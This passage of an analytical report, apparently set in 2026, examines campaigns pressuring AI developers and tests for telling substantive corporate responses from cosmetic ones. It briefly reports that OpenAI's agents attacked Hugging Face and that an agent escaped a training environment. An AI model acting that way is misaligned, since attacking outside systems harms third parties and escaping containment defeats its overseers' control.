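The companies' leaders were willing to endorse a warning that committed them to no specific action. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

### The hunger strikes

At the start of September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He wanted the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him.

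Trazzi asked DeepMind for a much smaller concession. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. If one rival refused, DeepMind could have carried on as before, but campaigners could still have cited his promise when they approached the next company.

DeepMind gave reporters a general statement that safety and responsible governance were priorities, and Hassabis made no such promise at the time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Reichstadter publicly. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, Sheremet after a little over two weeks, and Reichstadter after about a month. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, while Reichstadter was still outside. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

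A hunger strike works by making bystanders unwilling to tolerate the refusal of its demands. The bystanders who mattered most here were the companies' employees, who walked past the strikers and could have threatened to quit. Some may have been moved, but no group of them publicly took up the demands.

### The call to ban superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 100,000 people eventually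 signed, but the heads of the leading developers did not.

The statement avoided one weakness of the 2023 letter, which had set its threshold at one company's secret model. But it gave developers no specific task with a deadline, so a company could ignore it without visibly refusing. Six days later, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In early November, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. This accepted part of the campaigners' first condition, but it would let a company build the system first and work out how to control it before deployment.

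### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees had won a much more concrete demand in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned.

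In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew its Pentagon contract for Project Maven. Days later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than employees had asked for, because Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and recruitment. But the employees clearly caused the change. Google had defended its part in the project until they protested, and they had skills that Google needed and its rivals wanted.

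On 4 February 2025, Google removed the section of its principles listing applications it would not pursue, which had been in place for six years and eight months. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. That July the Defense Department awarded Google an agreement worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The old principles might have allowed that work, so the award doesn't prove that Google dropped the pledge to get the contract.

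Google had published the pledge on its website and could change it without anyone's consent. The risk of another employee revolt protected it, but that risk had shrunk. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, and in 2024 it fired around 50 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By 2025 its main rivals were also working with the military, so an engineer who left over the change would have had fewer places to go.

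### The argument that campaigns work slowly

Campaigners can reply that a refusal in the first year proves little, because a letter may first change what people worry about, then what politicians propose, and only then what companies do.

Public opinion shifted around the time of the letter. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But ChatGPT had come out on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people tried it during those months. The letter contributed to the news coverage of AI's dangers that spring, but the technology itself contributed more.

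The autumn of 2026 is a better test, because companies and legislators then proposed things that resemble what the campaigners had wanted.

| What campaigners asked for | Nearest measure by late 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| All labs stop training more powerful models for at least six months (2023) | Anthropic delays the main training of one model by at least six weeks | One company acts, and its research continues |
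| DeepMind says it would halt if its rivals did (2025) | Hassabis publicly supports a coordinated slowdown | He supported slowing down, not halting |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support (2025) | OpenAI proposes agreed limits; two members of Congress propose a ban | The limits have no starting point, and the ban is not law |
| Google never builds weapons (2018) | None | Google withdrew its narrower pledge in 2025 |

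The last row is a problem for the slow-change argument. Developers can eventually accept a demand they first refused, but they can also reverse a concession once the people who won it have lost their influence.

### Why the companies began to slow down

Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also argued that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

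This is evidence against the pause letter's influence, though Amodei had a reason not to credit the letter, since he would then have had to explain why Anthropic kept going for three and a half years. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that it would let authoritarian states build AI first.

Altman also pointed to events inside OpenAI, saying in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment.

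One campaign does have a documented link to Anthropic's decisions, but it came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. It did not ask for an immediate pause. At the start of September, Anthropic wrote that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed, and that it would soon explain how it would contribute (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's essay, published within two weeks, linked to the statement and used the statement's main phrase in its title.

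These employees had the kind of influence that Google's employees had in 2018. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), companies had offered some of the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers were pushing executives toward stronger safety measures. But some of Anthropic's leaders also signed the statement, so it partly reflected what managers already wanted. The earlier public campaigns may have influenced some of the employees, but no available evidence shows how many.

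Commercial interest could also explain part of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A joint slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Commercial interest explains the call for coordination better than it explains Anthropic's later decision to delay its own model, which gave rivals a chance to catch up.

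### What the delay and the proposed limits would do

Anthropic announced that delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

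Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will progress, expect the delay to achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the run waits and use those improvements when it starts. A six-week stop to all research would set progress back far more than a six-week stop to one part of it.

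The same forecasters thought more highly of another step Anthropic announced that day. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. The group's median forecast is that this would, if Anthropic kept it up, delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently support the forecast. The group also wants a pause as soon as possible, which gives it a reason to stress how little smaller steps achieve. But even if its estimates are several times too low, these measures fall far short of the extra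 "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

OpenAI published its proposal on the same day as Anthropic's delay. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a company prove its safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They also left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, which is close to the public support that the 2025 signatories had demanded. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

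Perplexity, the measure they suggested, is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought limiting perplexity would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because companies could game the limit. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest, so it might stay within the limit.

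### The bill to ban superintelligence

The campaigns' clearest influence is in Congress. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In some ways he went further than the 2025 signatories, because his ban would be permanent and they had left a way for theirs to end. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, much as the 2023 signatories wanted governments to step in if companies refused. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

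The 2023 letter gave Sanders a precedent to cite three years later. When he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers earlier in 2026, their announcement quoted the letter's call for governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" (Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

But Sanders also had more recent reasons. He told reporters that if the companies' leaders admitted they were losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Without the summer's incidents, he might not have introduced this bill, or fewer people might have been willing to listen.

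The bill has not become law and faces strong opposition. President Trump told the United Nations that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for a "more measured approach". The bill's definition of superintelligence may also cause trouble, because it covers systems that merely match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A court could decide that some models already on sale meet that definition.

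The threat of legislation may still have affected the companies. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI were building. A developer that expects regulation has good reason to propose rules it can accept and to show that it already follows some of them. If that was part of Anthropic's thinking, the campaigns influenced the company through the politicians they had helped persuade, but Anthropic hasn't said that it was.

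### The antitrust suit

The 2023 signatories asked every lab to pause because a company that stops alone can fall behind its rivals. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If Larkspur stops alone for six months, it ends up three months behind, whereas it keeps its lead if both stop. But the two companies would have to agree to this, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

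On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal agreement six days earlier, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's first essay, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' July statement, a petition meant to make a slowdown possible, as a sign that the coordination began months before (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

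The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public statements of support amounted to an agreement, especially since the companies had set no common date or limit. But the suit could make lawyers wary of the detailed commitments that a real joint pause would need. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one.

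The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Anthropic can therefore delay its model and wait 14 days before using the next one without adding to the plaintiffs' case, while OpenAI's agreed limits are much closer to what they want a court to forbid.

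## How to tell a substantive response from a cosmetic one

Anthropic changed its conduct when it delayed training its next model, while OpenAI, which proposed limits on superintelligence the same day, had so far changed only its stated position. Many responses to outside pressure are harder to classify. A substantive response changes what the company does, in a way that outsiders can check, and outlasts the attention that prompted it. A cosmetic response changes words or appearances and leaves the criticized practice largely in place. Organizational researchers have studied this difference for decades, and their work suggests what to check.

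### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, whether or not the structures help with the work. These structures can interfere with daily business or conflict with one another, but an organization that dropped them would lose public trust, so it keeps them on paper and lets its staff work around them. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling.

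Close inspection would expose the gap, so these organizations keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual. They also avoid data on results. Hospitals, for example, play down their cure rates. Outsiders often go along with this, and accrediting agencies and trustees accept an organization's credentials at face value.

Decoupling is easier where results are hard to judge. Customers soon notice if a factory makes faulty brakes, but nobody can easily tell whether a developer's safety team has made a catastrophe less likely. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, sets up a safety board that must approve every release, and managers send it each model the evening before launch. Larkspur can truthfully say that the board approved every model, even though the board never had time to find a problem.

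Meyer and Rowan didn't regard such arrangements as necessarily fraudulent. People who publicly commit to a structure may also work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical, so it suggests where practice might diverge from formal structure, but not how often it does.

### What companies publish under pressure

A company can also mislead people using only true information. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) describes selective disclosure, in which a company reveals many harmless facts and withholds the important ones. The full study, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007.

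They measured selective disclosure as the share of relevant environmental indicators a company disclosed minus the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators represented. In an earlier draft, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad that discloses 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81%. If those 22 cause only 51% of the damage, the railroad's score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A model card can mislead in the same way. If Larkspur published 18 of its 20 safety tests and left out the two on biological weapons and hacking, the card would look 90% complete while omitting most of what worried its critics.

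The companies that did the most environmental damage disclosed less selectively than cleaner ones. In the draft, a company whose environmental performance was one standard deviation worse scored almost half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. The relationship was stronger in countries with more environmental groups or stronger civil liberties, which suggests that heavy polluters feared getting caught. Across all companies, the number of environmental groups in a country made no clear difference to selective disclosure.

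These are correlations, and the measure may explain part of the result. A steelmaker that discloses only its greenhouse gases gets a low score because those gases cause most of its damage. The researchers adjusted for industry, but broad categories may not fully remove this problem. The average scores in the draft were below zero, so companies typically disclosed a larger share of their damage than of their indicators. The study is better evidence of when selective disclosure happens than of how common it is.

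Companies may also respond to criticism by advertising unrelated good deeds. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. They counted each company's press releases about charity, environmental programs and other socially beneficial work, which they called prosocial claims, in the six months before and after the boycott began. They paired each company with one that activists had not boycotted and that was similar in size, reputation and the number of prosocial claims it had made.

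The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.4 claims to 3.4, while the matched companies' average fell from 2.6 to 2.4. The boycotted companies therefore made roughly 50% more claims than the comparison would predict. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of claims. None of the press releases issued after a boycott began mentioned it, and companies that announced donations gave no more than before.

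McDonnell and King didn't test whether the companies also gave in to the boycotters, so a rise in good news doesn't show that a company refused. But their result does show that pressure can cause a response that doesn't address the complaint. If a chatbot company funds a youth charity a week after a family sues it, the lawsuit may well be the reason, but the funding doesn't change the chatbot.

### Facial analysis before and after a public audit

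Researchers have occasionally measured a product before and after public criticism. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, using products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found that all three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on the group they classified best. They sent the results to the companies that December and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

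In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table gives the gap between each product's error rates for the groups it classified worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
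| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had run the same test on their products in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start.

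The repeat test also corrected IBM's own account. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, which made the problem look nearly solved. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%, which was still an improvement. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

Later work suggests that companies mostly fixed what the auditors had measured. By the time of *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon had also released a new version after a public audit. Clarifai, whose gender classification nobody had publicly audited, showed notably larger disparities than Amazon and Microsoft. A US government study of 189 algorithms found that many still wrongly matched photos of different Asian or Black people far more often than photos of different white people. *Two-Face* (2021) also notes that disparities persisted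 in later audits. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020. Researchers have since turned to newer products, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin-tone bias in image generators from Google and OpenAI.

### The White House commitments

Whether companies keep broad promises is harder to measure. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

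The companies scored 53% on average, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run a trained model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero meant the researchers had found too little public evidence, so a company with good but secret security could score zero. High scores could also be misleading. Fourteen companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that produced either. Meta earned a point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-safety organizations. Eight months after the period the study covered, Reuters published Meta's rulebook allowing chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children.

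Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. This let them score vague promises consistently, but it could also give credit for the kind of prosocial claims that McDonnell and King counted. Nor could it show whether the companies had done anything they wouldn't have done anyway. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months.

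### Six questions to ask about a response

This research and the cases in earlier sections suggest six questions:

1. **Is the change specific?** Critics should be able to say what would count as breaking the promise.
2. **Can outsiders check it?** Testing a product is better than reading the company's description of it.
3. **Does it cost the company something?** The cost can be money, users, time or control.
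4. **Does it reach beyond the criticized case?** A company that fixes only the example in the newspaper may leave everyone else exposed.
5. **Is it hard to undo?** A company can edit its website in minutes, but it needs the other side's consent to change a contract.
6. **Was it still in force a year later?** By then most reporters have moved on.

The table applies these questions to six responses from earlier sections.

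| Response | Specific? | Can outsiders check it? | Costly? | Reaches further? | Hard to undo? | In force a year later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's equity memo, May 2024 | Yes | Partly: former staff can show their releases | Yes: OpenAI gave up a hold over critics | Yes: it covered most former staff | Partly: its legal force was uncertain | Yes |
| OpenAI's reporting policy, October 2024 | Partly: vague about safety concerns | Partly: the text, but not the results | Little | Yes: it covered current staff too | Partly: state law now requires some of it | Yes, and OpenAI later expanded it |
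| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, April 2025 | Partly: few safety results at first | Partly: the date and contents, but not the tests | Little | Partly: later models had cards, but Google set no deadline | Not until SB 53 | Not established |
| Meta's rulebook edits, August 2025 | Yes | No: Meta kept the new rules private | Little | No: other passages that Reuters had flagged stayed | No | Unknown |
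| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, October 2025 | Mostly | Partly: state officials can, but the public mostly can't | Potentially: a committee can halt releases | Yes: they cover all releases | Mostly: California must agree to end them | Yes |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, October 2025 | Yes | Partly: testers can pose as minors | Yes: the company lost users | Yes: it covers all minors | No: the company can reverse it | Apparently: no sign of a reversal |

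Of the six responses, OpenAI's equity memo gets the most unqualified yeses. The conditions on the company's restructuring are the hardest to undo, because OpenAI can't end them alone. Meta's edits score worst, although Meta made broader changes later that month. None of the six gets an unqualified yes on whether outsiders can check it. Even with the restructuring, the public can see who sits on the safety committee but not whether it has ever delayed a model.

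### A hard case: OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI's reporting policy is hard to judge because its text has improved but there is little evidence of how well it works. The policy is specific about reports to government agencies, which staff can make without telling the company first, but vaguer about how the company reviews safety concerns.

The policy is public, but outsiders can't see the results AIWI asked companies to publish, such as how many reports they receive. Meyer and Rowan would have expected an organization to keep this kind of information out of sight.

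The policy probably required OpenAI to give up only a little control. It lets staff go to the authorities without warning the company first, but the law already protected many such reports. But the policy covers current staff, so it goes well beyond the exit contracts that started the dispute.

OpenAI can also rewrite the policy, and its 2026 version dropped one protection for anonymous reporters. Some of the remaining policy is hard to undo because California's SB 53 now requires it.

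The policy is therefore a substantive response for an employee who wants to approach a government agency, but its value is unproven for one who wants the company to reconsider a launch. The dismissals of three safety researchers in October 2026 do not necessarily show decoupling, because the policy never promised to protect contacts with outside experts. Evidence that OpenAI had fired one of them for a report the policy did protect would change this judgment. Figures on how OpenAI handles reports would also be more informative than another revision of the text.

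### Where the test can mislead

The money or effort a change takes is useful evidence of how serious a company is, but it doesn't measure how much good the change does. It was easy for Meta to delete a few passages from its rulebook, but staff and contractors used the rules to train its chatbots, so the deletion may have changed what the chatbots told children. The facial-analysis companies benefited from their own fixes, since their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

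An empty promise can also become useful later. xAI published a voluntary numerical limit on dishonest answers, which let critics show that it had exceeded the limit. Safety frameworks that might have seemed cosmetic in 2025 soon mattered more, because SB 53 required large developers to follow theirs.

Outside checks can themselves be cosmetic. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of software that analyzes DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, which an audit can satisfy without fully assessing bias. A critic should therefore ask what the auditor was allowed to examine and what happens to the company if the results are bad.

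The one-year mark is arbitrary. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted more than six years before Google withdrew it, so it would have passed. A measure can also disappear for a good reason. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and within a year it replaced that protection with a stronger one, a ban on open-ended chat for teenagers. A better test is whether the protection survived, even if the original measure was replaced.

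The most serious weakness of the six questions is that none of them covers whether the harm decreased. Raji and Buolamwini could measure improvement by counting errors on a fixed set of photographs, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety committee prevented. Even for Character.AI's ban, no published data show how many minors still get past the age checks or have moved to services with fewer protections. Combining the answers into a score would be a mistake, because a company could do well on every question with an expensive, permanent measure that protected nobody.

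## Why some interventions worked and others did not

OpenAI began to back down over its exit contracts on the day a journalist exposed them. More than 30,000 people asked developers to pause training, but none did. Two theories from business research help explain such differences. Stakeholder salience concerns which outsiders managers listen to, and private politics concerns when a company gives in to them.

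### Being heard and winning a concession

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) argues that managers attend first to people whose claims on the company seem legitimate and urgent, and who seem to have power over it. Managers can usually ignore someone with only one of these attributes. The signatories of the pause letter had an urgent claim that many people thought legitimate, but no power over the developers. Altman answered them and OpenAI carried on, roughly as the theory would predict. A family suing over a child's death has power as well, because a court can award damages or order changes to the product.

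But managers may listen carefully to someone and still decide that the demand is too expensive. Baron (2003), in *Private Politics*, used his title for conflicts that people settle without relying on lawmaking or the courts. Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, then modeled a campaign as a demand, a promised reward for meeting it and a threatened harm for refusing. The company gives in if

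$$\pi(x_D) + r \ge \pi(x_0) - h$$

Here $\pi(x_0)$ is the developer's profit under current practice, $\pi(x_D)$ its profit if it meets the demand, $r$ the reward and $h$ the harm. The developer yields when the harm plus the reward is at least as large as the profit it would give up.

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier, expects a profit of $500 million. Former employees want it to drop a contract clause that forbids criticism. Dropping the clause would cost Larkspur $2 million and bring no reward, but refusing would cost it $20 million through bad press and resignations. Larkspur would have $498 million if it yielded and $480 million if it refused, so it drops the clause.

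Now suppose the same people make the same threat but want Larkspur to pause training for six months, which would cost it $300 million. Pausing would leave it with $200 million, so it refuses, and would keep refusing until the threat was 15 times larger. If its rivals paused too, the cost might fall to $60 million. Larkspur would still refuse, but a threat only three times larger than the original would be enough to make it pause.

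Before it gives in, a company also has to believe that doing so will end the campaign. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company fights if it expects the activists to follow a victory with a bigger demand. The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so a developer that agreed could reasonably have expected a request for more.

Baron's definition of private politics excludes lawsuits and action by attorneys general, but a court order is a harm that fits easily into the inequality. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, adds a regulator to a model of this kind. In their model, companies change their practices to head off regulation, and activists keep up boycotts partly to make regulation more likely. A campaign with little power of its own can therefore succeed if the company thinks legislators may respond to it. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for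 minors, announced the day after senators introduced a bill on the subject, fits this well.

### What studies of boycotts found

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had already declined. The number of people taking part seems to matter less. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that media attention predicts success better than petition signatures do, and that a typical boycott has little effect on sales.

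Investors react to boycotts. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) summarizes King's later study of 133 boycotts against 177 companies. Share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. At that rate, ten days of coverage would take about $7 billion off a company worth $100 billion. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) found that an early fall in the share price had only a marginal effect on later coverage, which suggests that reporters were not simply following the boycotts that were already hurting companies.

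About a quarter of these boycotts won some concession. The true rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample includes only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, suspects that most fail and that people remember the ones that worked. His example of a success is Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to sink an oil storage platform at sea. Drivers could easily buy gasoline elsewhere, and Shell's sales in Germany fell by 20% to 30% before it gave in.

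Chatbot users can switch about as easily as those drivers. But OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly during any of the disputes compared below, so bad press could hurt the company only through its employees, customers and private investors.

### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the first public pressure to the first concession. The costs are rough judgments.

| Case | Lever | Demand | Cost of yielding | Days to first response | Still in force? |
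|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Leaked rulebook | Stop allowing romantic talk with children | Low | Changed before publication | Unknown: the rules are private |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Leaked contracts, staff anger | Stop threatening equity, release people who signed | Low | 0 | Apparently |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Cancelled subscriptions | Bring the model back | Low | 3 at most | No: retired in February 2026 |
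| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Press criticism | Publish a safety report | Low | 7 | Partly: no deadline for later reports |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Staff and customers | Tighter limits on surveillance | Low to medium | 3 | Not established |
| AIWI's campaign | Publicity | Publish whistleblowing policies | Low | None from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI | No concession |
| Raine v. OpenAI, 2025 | Lawsuit | Parental controls, age checks | Medium | 7 | Apparently |
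| Sora, 2025 | Threat of lawsuits | Ask owners before using characters | Medium | 3 | App closed in April 2026 |
| Character.AI, 2024–25 | Lawsuits, then regulators | Protect minors | Low for warnings, medium for the ban | 0 for warnings, 372 for the ban | Apparently |
| Grok images, 2026 | Official deadlines, national blocks | Stop undressing real people | Medium | 7 | Partly: testers still got such images |
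| Project Maven, 2018 | Staff protest | End the contract, never build weapons | Medium | About 60 | No: Google withdrew its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| Attorneys general and OpenAI, 2025 | Power to seek a court order | Keep the nonprofit in control | Medium | 129 after OpenAI published its plan | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Complaint under SB 53 | Apply promised safeguards | Medium | None | No concession |
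| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Contract, supply chain label | Drop the last two limits | Low in money | Refused after 2 | No concession |
| Musk v. OpenAI, 2024–26 | Lawsuit | Undo the commercial structure | High | None | No concession |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Publicity | Stop training for six months | High | None | No concession |

Nine of the eleven concessions began within a week. The two slower ones concerned a military contract and control of the whole company, which managers could hardly settle quickly. Neither of the two most expensive demands won anything. How quickly a company conceded was a poor guide to how long the concession lasted. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within three days but retired it six months later, while the attorneys general took months to win a concession that has lasted.

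### Matched pairs

The attorneys general and Musk both objected to OpenAI's restructuring. Both could threaten a costly delay, though Musk's threat had weakened in March 2025 when a judge refused to halt the conversion. Salience theory would attribute their different results to legitimacy, because Musk owned a competitor and the attorneys general represented the public. The inequality also points to how much OpenAI could gain by satisfying each of them. OpenAI could satisfy the attorneys general and close its deal by keeping the nonprofit in control. Musk kept suing after that concession, so OpenAI had much less to gain by trying to satisfy him.

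This comparison may be unfair to Musk. He wanted more than the two attorneys general did, and his lawsuit may have made OpenAI more willing to reach an agreement with them. Baron, Neale and Rao ran an online experiment in which a company faced one confrontational activist and one cooperative one. The more harm the confrontational activist could do, the more the company offered to work with the cooperative one.

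The campaign against OpenAI's exit terms succeeded, and the pause letter failed. Both received heavy coverage, so media attention can't explain the difference. The number of supporters can't either, since the letter had tens of thousands of signatories and the successful campaign had a few former employees and a journalist. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 disputes over AI and found a similar contrast. In four that ended within a year, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a specific decision, and the institution had an easy alternative. British officials, for example, dropped an algorithm for grading exams in 2020 and used teachers' assessments instead. OpenAI's exit terms had already silenced identifiable people, executives had signed them, and the company could stop using them. The pause letter concerned harm that hadn't happened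 yet, and its demand threatened the industry's commercial plans.

But these two cases also differ in the year, the evidence and the company's reputation at the time, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. Google's two disputes with its own staff are easier to compare. After Project Maven, employees protested without success against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google only had to let the Maven contract lapse, whereas the Nimbus contract, according to Pi and colleagues, prevents it from withdrawing its services. That supports the inequality, though Google's employees had also lost some of their bargaining power by then.

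GPT-4o provides an even closer comparison, because the company, the model and the demand were the same both times. OpenAI yielded the first time but refused in February 2026. By then few users still chose the model, so refusing would hurt the company less, and it faced more lawsuits over ChatGPT, which probably made yielding riskier.

### Other explanations

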